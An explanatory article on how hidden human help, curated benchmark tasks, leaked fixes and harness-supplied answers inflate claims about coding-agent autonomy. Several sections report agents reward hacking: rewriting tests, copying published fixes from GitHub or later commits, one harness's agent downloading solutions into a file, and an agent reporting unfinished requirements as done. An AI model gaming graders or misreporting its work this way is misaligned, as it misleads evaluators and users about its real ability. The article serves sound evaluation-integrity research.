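# Hidden Human Help in Measurements of Coding Agent Autonomy: How to Find It, Count It and Correct for It

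## What an autonomy claim says and where human help can enter

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps. It reads files, runs commands in a terminal, edits code, and uses the results to choose its next step, until it reports that the job is done or hits a limit. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Companies and researchers often describe what agents achieve in terms of autonomy. They might report that an agent fixed 80% of a set of bugs, worked for two days, or built an application with nobody at the keyboard. People may have contributed to any of these results, even if the headline doesn't mention it.

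A coding agent consists of a model and a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory and runs the loop it works in. An agent's score measures the two together, and the harness can affect it a good deal. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Tessl, collects public scores for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of terminal jobs. The model solved 58.0% of them in Claude Code and 79.8% in a harness named ForgeCode.

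### One benchmark task, from bug report to hidden tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. The best-known one for coding agents, SWE-bench, is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers keep their projects. Users report bugs there by filing issues, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, often with new tests that check the repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with a test that failed before the change and passed after it. Each of these became a task.

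One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and includes the error message, which shows that the program used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The agent gets this text and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It has to find the function and rewrite it so that it always sets `kern` before using it. The agent then submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add.

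The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of these tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code; here, one checks that `kernS` now turns the text into the right formula. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the repair, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if both groups pass.

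A patch can look right and still fail. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, Jimenez and colleagues found that a model edited the correct function but wrote the code as if a certain setting were always on. A hidden test with the setting off caught the mistake. Tests can also miss mistakes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes another SymPy patch that passed the benchmark's tests although it was wrong. Tests are one kind of verifier, which is whatever the agent or the grader uses to check whether work is right, and a score can be no more reliable than its verifier.

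Nobody steps in while the agent works on the `kernS` bug, but one person wrote the clear bug report, another wrote the test, and researchers set the rule used to select the task.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The agent solved 80% of the tasks" is a claim about a particular set of tasks and a particular way of grading. To check it, a reader needs to know how people chose the tasks, which harness the agent ran in, how many attempts it had and what the tests covered. These details can matter more than the headline figure. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests that rejected correct work, and others had thin tests that accepted incomplete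 work. A high pass rate also doesn't imply that the tasks are big. The research group Epoch AI notes that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench, in under an hour. Code that passes the tests may also not be mergeable, meaning good enough for a project's maintainer to accept without further human work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours per task defining that higher standard.

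"The agent ran for 30 hours" is a claim about elapsed time, and the evidence for it is a log of the start, the stop, the pauses and every human message in between. Even a perfect log doesn't show whether the work was any good. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between autumn 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic treats this measure as imperfect, since a better model may finish the same job sooner and a slow agent looks more autonomous than a quick one. The software trainer Jason Gorman writes in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that in the long runs where he was reasonably sure nobody had intervened, the agent had not done the work reliably. That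 is one practitioner's experience, reported in a blog post, but it rightly distinguishes running for a long time without help from doing the work reliably.

"The agent built a product" is a claim about an object. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) reports a run of several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing that produced a playable first-person shooter. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes work with the stated aim of building complete applications without human intervention. Checking such a claim requires a copy of the product that outsiders can install and try to break, the original instructions, the full code history and the messages sent during the run. It also requires a count of the projects that failed, because one finished game shows that success is possible but not how often it happens.

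"The agent can do tasks that take a person five hours" is a claim about difficulty. It usually rests on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says plainly that this is not the time an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way. The two can differ widely. In Anthropic's comparison, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

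The evidence for a difficulty claim is how long humans take on the same tasks, under the same conditions, together with the agent's success rate without help. Human times depend on who the humans are. METR's contractors start a task without prior context, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new hire than for someone who knows the project. The kind of task also matters. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still did worse where the work called for judgment, and when asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful.

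### Where people can contribute

Human assistance is any task-specific human contribution to a result, before, during or after the run. A general harness that comes with the agent is part of the system under test. A tool that somebody wrote for the task at hand is assistance. It can enter at six points:

1. Choosing and cleaning the tasks. After 93 developers had screened SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI and 68.3% of the sample had dropped out, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the cleaned set, against 16% on the original.
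2. Information given to the agent. When Jimenez and colleagues handed the model Claude 2 the very files that the human repair had changed, its score went from 1.96% to 4.8%.
3. Tests and tools built around the agent. An engineer writes a test suite for the program the agent is supposed to build, and every failing test points to the next thing to fix.
4. Messages during the run. A developer stops Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample.
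5. Choice among attempts. The agent tries eight times, and a person publishes the attempt that worked.
6. Repair or regrading afterwards. Someone fixes the last bug before the demonstration, or looks again at a failed run and counts it as a success.

An intervention is a human act that changes what the agent does next, such as a message during a run. A correction between two sessions of the same project also counts, though it is easy to overlook when nobody intervened during either session.

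Either a person or software can choose among an agent's attempts. The SWE-bench leaderboard lists simple agents alongside systems that make several attempts and review them. Picking the winner is part of a system's ability if the system does it without the hidden tests, but not if a person does it or the choice relies on the grader's answers. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents eight attempts at each of 280 long programming jobs. A single attempt succeeded 51% of the time on average (the pass@1 score), while at least one of the eight succeeded on 71% of the jobs (pass@8). Someone who could always spot a successful attempt would therefore raise the score from 51% to 71% with no change in the agent.

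### What hidden help is not

Help is hidden when the headline claim does not disclose it. Jimenez and colleagues disclosed the help in their run with hand-picked files by reporting it as a separate "oracle" setting, and they warned that an engineer may not know in advance which files need changing. A reader can therefore set aside the 4.8% from that run. A disclosure deep in an appendix is less useful because many people who repeat a number never read that far.

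An agent may satisfy the grader without doing the work, for instance by rewriting a test it was supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a different problem from hidden human help, because the agent exploits a weakness in the verifier on its own. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. People are regrading the run in this case, but they remove a success when they catch a cheat.

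Human help can also enter when a model trains on the answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and so does much of the text that companies train models on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. When given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited the change that Django's developers had made to a rule for valid usernames. The developers had written that change for Django's users, long before the run.

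From outside, a memorized answer can look the same as a hint from a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A log of human messages would not have revealed this. New, private tasks would have prevented it, but they do not stop a colleague from answering the agent's questions partway through a task.

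### Leaving the agent alone

Someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how well it works without human help. Cuadron and Gupta tested this directly. Each of their 280 jobs is a chain of 20 requests taken from the history of a real Python project. The agent gets one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and continues from the code as it left it. Hidden tests grade every step, and the agent never sees the results.

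The agents completed 95% of individual requests. When they worked through the 20-step chains alone, they finished with fully working code 51% of the time and completed every step without a miss or breakage 39% of the time. Much of that drop comes from compounding, since 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.36. But earlier errors also led to later ones. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests that started from sound code and 61.1% of those that started with three or more failures already present. The agents also judged finished work poorly, and were right 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct.

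Cuadron and Gupta then added a very small amount of help. After each failed request, the agent got an automatic message that verification had failed and one chance to make a repair. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains between 1 and 22 percentage points depending on the model, though a previously passing test also broke in more chains. A developer who glances at the screen and types "that's wrong" gives the agent the same information. Suppose a company reports the 59% and leaves out the developer. A customer who runs the agent overnight with no developer should expect something nearer 51%, unless they have an equally good automatic check. So it matters what the help was and whether the customer will still have it.

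A result obtained with human help is still useful, as long as the reader knows about the help. Most agents work under some supervision anyway. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents had a human in the loop in some way. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These staff results include human help, and they are useful to any team that works the same way.

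Some human work makes a measurement more accurate. One task that OpenAI's reviewers examined required the agent to produce the exact warning message that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. Failing this task shows very little about an agent's ability. Removing such tasks probably made GPT-4o's score more accurate. OpenAI checked that the score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which a shift towards easier tasks would not explain.

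Evaluators can also measure the help instead of banning it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They separate it from capability, so a very able agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy. They sketch an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first works alone. If it misses a set success rate, a person on standby starts to approve or reject its actions, then, if needed, gives advice and later shares the work, recording each contribution. The result is the least involvement with which the agent reaches the target. This test is expensive because an agent that needs the most help has to go through the tasks five times.

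## Check which tasks were chosen and how people prepared them

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 30. A reviewer then drops 40 tasks, including 4 that the agent solved. That leaves 26 solved out of 60, so the score rises from 30% to 43% even though the agent hasn't changed.

The score rose because the agent did worse on the dropped tasks (10% solved) than on the whole set (30%). In general, if an agent solves S of N tasks and someone drops n of them, including s that it solved, the new score is (S − s)/(N − n). This is higher than the old score whenever s/n is below S/N.

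A reader who sees only the 43%, and learns that 40 tasks are missing, can still put limits on the original score. It would be 26% if the agent had failed all 40 and 66% if it had solved them all. Narrowing that range takes the list of candidate tasks, the reason for each removal and the agent's results on the removed tasks. A good way to start is to write down how many tasks were left after each step. Most of these counts are public for SWE-bench Verified:

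| Step | Left | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from 12 Python projects | about 90,000 | Researchers chose popular projects |
| Original SWE-bench | 2,294 | The change resolved an issue and came with a suitable test |
| Sample for human review | 1,699 | Random draw |
| Tasks without a serious flaw | about 540 | Developers' grades |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | OpenAI kept as many long tasks as possible and drew the rest at random |

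### How developers cut SWE-bench to 500 tasks

OpenAI first had its own engineers label 50 tasks, which it used to test the developers who applied to do the review. The developers who passed then judged whether each issue gave enough information and whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. Three developers graded every task on both questions from 0 to 3, where a 2 or a 3 meant that the task should be removed, and the harshest grade counted. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and many for both.

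Taking the harshest of three grades throws out some sound tasks. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, the three together would discard 27% of them. OpenAI conceded that its filter was probably too strict, but accepted this to be more confident about the tasks that remained.

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one, and these scores can be used to estimate how it did on the rejected tasks. The tasks that passed screening were 31.7% of the sample, so if GPT-4o solved a third of them, they account for about 10.5 of the original 16 points. The other 5.5 points would then come from the rejected 68.3%, a solve rate of about 8%. The estimate is rough because the final 500 tasks aren't a random sample of those that passed, but it suggests that many rejected tasks were unfair but not impossible.

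The review also changed the mix of tasks. Developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need more than an hour for 22.2% of the original tasks, but for only 9% (45) of the final 500. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is OpenAI's main evidence that the review repaired the benchmark rather than just shifting it toward easier tasks. This rise was clearest in the two easiest groups, which had the most tasks. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, which matter most for claims about autonomy.

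The case for this kind of filtering is strong. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 70%. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and a score that is too low could hide that danger.

### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark in 2026

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws, although all of them had passed the 2024 review.

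In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change Pylint, a program that checks Python code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the issue, so the tests would crash on a working solution that named the function differently. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. A SymPy task described one bug in a function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

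If nobody could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score on the benchmark would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of it. Models had also memorized some of the answers, so scores could keep rising for reasons that had little to do with skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI audited only tasks where o3 struggled, which was a sensible way to find out why models fail but would be a poor basis for a corrected score. Tests that let wrong patches through are more likely to be found among the tasks that models pass. An agent that solved exactly the 362 tasks outside the audit would score 72.4%. Deleting the 82 flawed tasks would raise its score to 86.6%, and any successes due to weak tests would still count.

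OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro dealt with this problem better. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis or any attempt. They found 249 broken tasks. For 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which helps the agent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it.

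### Scores on part of a benchmark

People often report results on a subset of a benchmark, and others tend to omit the subset's name when they repeat the number. In August 2024, the top agents scored 20% on SWE-bench and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version whose makers had chosen easier tasks, so anyone who quoted the Lite score as a SWE-bench score more than doubled the result.

Running only a subset of a benchmark sometimes hardly changes the score. Epoch AI runs the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. An agent that scores 80% on those would score between 77.4% and 80.6% on the full set, whatever its results on the other 16.

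The source of the tasks can make a much bigger difference. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 tasks into a public set, a held-out private set, and a commercial set built on code bought from startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks, or 25.9% with a spending limit of $2 per task, and 15.7% of the commercial ones. The gap is either 26 points or 10, depending on which public figure is comparable, so a reader also needs to know the budget behind each score. Either way, the commercial figure is more relevant to a company with private code. Epoch AI raises a similar concern about SWE-bench Verified, which consists mostly of simple bug fixes in well-known open-source projects.

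When a company tests its model on an internal benchmark, outsiders can't retrace any of these steps. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched with a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal) without saying what the tasks were or who had vetted them. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail, including what reviewers removed and a second score on any cleaner subset. He also points out that OpenAI published the findings of its 2026 audits but not the label for each task, which others would need to recalculate a score.

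### Telling repair from selection

Removing a task that would be unfair to any agent repairs a benchmark, but removing a task because a particular agent failed it favors that agent. A reader can tell the two apart by checking whether people fixed their criteria in advance and applied them without seeing the agent's results.

The 2024 review does well by this standard. Its criteria covered the issue and the tests, and a task's grade didn't depend on whether any model had solved it. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it was also testing its own model, but it published the rubric and all the labels, so others can check its decisions.

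SWE-bench Lite shows that choosing task criteria in advance, without seeing any results, isn't enough. A rule such as "keep only short fixes" will still raise the scores of nearly all agents. The criteria also have to select tasks for fairness, not difficulty. An easier set is fine as long as it's described as one.

Choosing tasks by how models performed on them can also lower a score. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a set of 100 office tasks in a simulated organization, kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once. A model can fail a task it usually solves, so this rule lets in some tasks because of a single unlucky run. Three of the four models were also among the eleven in the final comparison, and *CoworkerBench* acknowledges that the selection may favor the other eight.

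People often discover a broken task only because an agent failed it. To decide whether to remove it, they can mix the failed tasks with a random sample of solved ones, hide the outcomes, and ask reviewers to judge them all by the same written criteria. If the reviewers reject tasks from both groups, the people running the benchmark can remove those tasks for every agent and report the scores before and after. They would still need to check the solved tasks that weren't sampled before calling the new score corrected.

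### The rewritten task descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro

People can also change the task descriptions without changing the list of tasks. Deng and colleagues wanted harder problems than those in SWE-bench, so they left out small edits. The reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files. The original records of changes this large were often incomplete, with some of the discussion in screenshots or links. People therefore rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the reference solution and the tests. Where necessary, they also listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests relied on.

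One task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every book. The problem statement is a request to add Google Books as a backup source of book information. The requirements specify the name of the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and the exact web address format for storing the results. They also include an instruction to add new identifiers to a record's list of sources without replacing the existing ones.

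Deng and colleagues tested how much these additions helped. With all the additions, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With only the problem statement, they solved 8.4% and 8.2%, respectively. Roughly two thirds of the successes depended on the extra text.

The paper's explanation is that the tests accept only a narrow range of solutions, so the additions stop them from rejecting good work. That must be part of the reason for the gain, since no agent could reliably guess the name `stage_from_google_books`. But the instruction about identifiers is a design decision, and a developer without the list would have to work it out from the code or ask somebody. Because the same tests graded both versions, the experiment can't separate the effect of fairer grading from the effect of this kind of guidance. Engineers could find out by reading the patches from the runs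 without requirements and counting how many worked but used the wrong names.

Deng and colleagues say openly that their scores measure how well a model carries out a change after receiving detailed instructions, not how well it resolves ambiguity. The human help becomes hidden when someone quotes the score as the share of software problems that an agent can handle alone.

### Assignments with scattered requirements

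*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) leaves much of the specification for the agent to find. Each of its 101 assignments uses a real software project, and the agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. It starts with a brief handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions, and then write the code. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the study, adds that the note averages just over 200 words, the key requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, and the agent has eight hours.

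The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for the new work. An assignment counted as complete only if all of its tests passed. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, and no other model completed more than one.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start. Its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but it still finished only 8 assignments. Seed Evolving, the third-best model, showed the same pattern.

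Those 16 points are an estimate of how much the specification helps when someone else has already put it together. On most benchmarks, people do this work before the agent starts, and the score doesn't account for it. Gorinova and colleagues note that every SWE-bench task comes with a clearly filed issue, while practitioners tend to name specification quality, not model ability, as their main bottleneck.

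But missing requirements can't be the main reason so few assignments were finished, because supplying them didn't raise the number finished. With only 8 successes in 101, a small effect would be hard to see, but a large one should have been visible. *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) found much the same when agents took over existing projects and had to recover the requirements from past conversations. The agents delivered complete work 4.95% of the time, and 8.11% of the time when given the correct requirements. With those requirements, their code nearly always built and usually left existing features intact, but it passed the tests for the requested change only 9% of the time.

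One likely reason is the size of the work. The reference solutions in SWE-CoWork add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, far more than those in SWE-Bench Pro, and a single failed test fails the whole assignment. Failures compound as they did in Cuadron and Gupta's 20-step chains. If each test had a 79% chance of passing, ten independent tests would all pass only about 9% of the time.

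Agents also lost track of what they had already learned. Lei and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 usually put its first question to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that its colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked the model to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed because of the implementation, even though the agent knew the requirement. Of the 826 requirements that the model reported as done, 255 failed their tests.

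The benchmark may account for some of the gap. Its hidden tests could be too strict, as OpenAI found in both benchmarks it audited, and with all-or-nothing grading, one unfair test can fail an otherwise finished assignment. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also plays the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more or less helpful. These possibilities would explain the false reports of finished work only if bad tests caused a large share of those 255 failures.

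Anyone checking an autonomy claim should therefore ask who wrote the specification, what they had to find out first and how long it took. If an engineer spends three hours collecting requirements and an agent then does two hours' worth of programming, the agent has completed a two-hour task. Calling it a five-hour task would credit the agent with the engineer's work.

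## Check what the agent was told and what answers it could reach

A good specification tells an agent what the software should do. People can also tell the agent how to do it, or leave a finished solution where the agent can find it. Benchmarks built from old bugs are especially exposed to this because a developer has already fixed every bug in them, and the fix still exists, often next to a discussion of how to write it. An agent that finds either has less left to do.

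### Assisted and unassisted models, and Devin's 13.86%

The original SWE-bench paper measured how much it helps a model to be given the files it needs to change. The benchmark's projects average 438,000 lines of code, far more than a model could read in 2023, so something had to choose which files to show it. When Jimenez and colleagues used a search program that picks files sharing words with the issue, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% in the "oracle" setting, where it got the files that the developers had changed. One reason for the gap is that the version of the search program used for the 1.96% result found at least one of those files for only 35% of the tasks. Claude 2 solved 5.9% when the researchers also hid everything in those files except the code around the developers' edits.

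The startup Cognition relied on this distinction when it launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. Wu (2024) reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin had solved 13.86% of the issues, against 1.96% for the best earlier "unassisted" model and 4.80% for the best "assisted" one. By "unassisted", Wu meant only that nobody had told Devin which files to edit, which does not rule out other help.

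The same announcement showed Devin doing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork, but the benchmark result is easier to check because Cognition published its method. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says Devin attempted a random 570 of the 2,294 tasks and solved 79, or about 14%. The sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so luck doesn't explain the lead over Claude 2's 4.80%. The harness might explain much of it, because Claude 2 had to write a patch from the files it was shown, while Devin could search the whole project, run code and revise its work for up to 45 minutes. Cognition acknowledged that neither earlier score was strictly comparable and used the higher one in its chart.

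Cognition gave Devin a standard prompt with the issue text, and nobody sent it messages during the run. To guard against leaked answers, staff deleted all later versions of the project from its workspace, cut the link to GitHub, and read the successful runs to make sure Devin hadn't found the fix elsewhere. Cognition published its grading code and Devin's patches, so outsiders can regrade the result, but they would need the full transcripts to confirm that Devin didn't look anything up.

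In a separate experiment, Cognition gave Devin the final tests along with the issue, and Devin solved 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of the new successes was a Django task whose test required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed. With only 100 tasks, the true rate could be from about 15% to 32%. Cognition kept this figure separate from its headline score and said it was not comparable with other SWE-bench results.

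### Solutions in the comments and the issue text

Each SWE-bench task includes material that the agent is not supposed to see. The field `hints_text` holds comments that people posted before the first version of the fix. Jimenez and colleagues expected these comments to contain suggestions and pseudocode for the solution, and did not use them in their experiments. In a statement quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Some critical issues with the SWE-bench dataset*, the benchmark's creators have since said that leaderboard entries may not use `hints_text` in any way. They conceded that their paper had never stated this explicitly. A developer who loads the whole task record into the prompt could therefore break the rule without knowing it.

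Leaving out the comments doesn't help if the person who filed the issue also described the fix. SWE-Bench+, a 2024 audit by Reem Aleithan and colleagues at York University, was an early attempt to measure this problem. They manually compared GPT-4's successful patches, produced in a harness called SWE-agent, with the developers' own. For 32.67% of the successful patches, the issue or its comments contained the solution. Some patches had passed only because the tests were weak. After they filtered out both kinds, the score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

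That drop combines two problems, though people sometimes attribute it to leaked solutions alone. Counting only the leaked solutions as failures would give a score of about 8.4%, which is probably still too low. GPT-4 might have solved some of these tasks without the leak, and the audit treated the comments as part of the model's input, which they shouldn't have been.

In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter confirmed that the issue text for a SymPy task contained the solution, but disputed the audit's verdict that two Django patches were wrong. In one, the developers had written `reversed(self.dict)` and the model had written `reversed(self.dict.keys())`, which do the same thing in Python. This evidence comes from a forum comment, but anyone can check it by running the code. SWE-Bench+ established that some issues give away the answer, but its percentages are unreliable. They also describe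 a 2024 agent on a benchmark whose cleaned-up version OpenAI stopped reporting in 2026.

In a newer study of a different benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and classed 22 (3%) as giving away part of the solution or the tests. Language models screened the tasks first. Engineers then checked each complaint and rejected 26 complaints of leaked solutions, so an automated count of leaks needs human confirmation.

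### Fixes left in the project's history

Programmers track changes to a project with Git, which stores each saved version as a commit. To set up a task, a benchmark's creators return the project to the commit just before the fix. The later commits, including the one that contains the answer, can remain in the same folder.

According to the US standards agency NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were searching the commit history and finding information about the project's future. The benchmark's maintainers called this a bug because their code for hiding later commits had missed some. They released corrected images (the packaged software environments that agents work in) and said the bug had affected a tiny fraction of runs. They based that estimate on a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs at the time, so the estimate is weak evidence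 about any particular score.

A small fraction can also grow during training, because training reinforces any behavior that earns rewards. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment where a model trained on the faulty images tended to earn its rewards by looking at later commits. Xiaomi moved its evaluations to the corrected images and cleaned the images it had built for training.

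The problem extended beyond SWE-bench. Poolside, another model developer, found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used exposed answers through the project's history or a web search. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside removed the history from the affected images, searched its own runs for copied answers and found no significant problem. Evaluators could have foreseen the exposure, because Cognition had deleted later commits in March 2024, more than a year before the SWE-bench discovery.

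### Fixes on the public web

Deleting later commits achieves little if the agent can open the project's page on GitHub. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. A language model that wasn't told which runs had passed read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and had searched the project's history for it in 9%. Cursor was still using images from before the history was cleaned. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

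Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the history removed and the internet closed, except for sites that distribute software packages. These are the test pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Channels open | Channels closed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

If Cursor had counted every run with a retrieved fix as a failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%. It scored 73% in the rerun, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without the published fix. Dan and colleagues saw the same thing in an earlier round of their repairs. A leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub. The 114 lost successes are 16% of the benchmark's tasks, close to the drop that Cursor measured for Opus 4.8.

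Closing the internet also takes away documentation that a programmer would normally use, and removing the history takes away useful older commits. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point under the same restrictions, so they did little harm to at least one capable agent. Newer agents may make better use of legitimate sources and lose more without them.

Cursor has an interest here because it promotes its own private benchmark as the better alternative. However, Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a result that a company wouldn't choose to publish for marketing.

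These rates don't carry over to other models or setups. When Dan and colleagues ran the newer Claude Opus 5 with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of 642 runs. Jain notes that attempts to find answers became more common when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. An instruction that looks harmless can therefore change how much of a score comes from other people's fixes.

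### Answers supplied by the harness

The developers of a harness can also put answers within the agent's reach themselves. Terminal-Bench's maintainers described several such cases in an update on the integrity of the leaderboard for their benchmark, which tests agents on tasks in a command-line terminal. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. The maintainers removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologized publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, had copied each task's tests into the workspace of its agent, Pilot. QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by leftover internal testing code, and the maintainers removed Pilot but invited the company to resubmit. Neither score is usable, though intent matters when deciding on a penalty.

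ForgeCode is harder to classify. Its agent starts each job by writing a file called `AGENTS.md`, which normally holds instructions for working on a project. According to Terminal-Bench, the agent had several times downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, and the maintainers changed the score of those attempts to 0. DebugML's 2026 audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, instead treats the answers as something the harness fed to the model. The solution was somebody else's work in both cases, but it counts as hidden human help if ForgeCode's developers wrote the answers and as reward hacking if the agent fetched them during the run. An outsider can find out which it was by comparing the files that shipped with the harness against the log of commands from each run.

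Looked-up solutions also affect comparisons between harnesses. They may explain some of ForgeCode's 22-point lead over Claude Code with the same model, so it isn't safe to credit the whole lead to better design until someone has checked the runs.

Terminal-Bench now requires full transcripts for every successful attempt, and a language model reviews them. An attempt that used a solution from the internet scores 0. This is reasonable for a competition because it removes the incentive to look for solutions, but it's too harsh as an estimate of ability, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks alone.

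### What counts as a hint

Agents need some instructions, and one like "run the tests before you finish" is not a hint. To tell instructions from hints, it helps to ask who wrote the text, what they knew at the time, and whether it would be useful on other tasks.

A general instruction would help on projects that its author has never seen. It is part of the harness, and customers get it with the agent. Project documentation was in the repository before the task began and is meant for anyone working on the project. It may describe how to run the tests or which coding style to follow. An agent should be allowed to read it, as a new employee would.

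A hint comes from someone who knew something about the solution to a particular task, and it reduces the work of finding or designing that solution. Naming the file to edit is a hint, as the oracle experiment showed. A warning about a mistake made in earlier attempts is also a hint.

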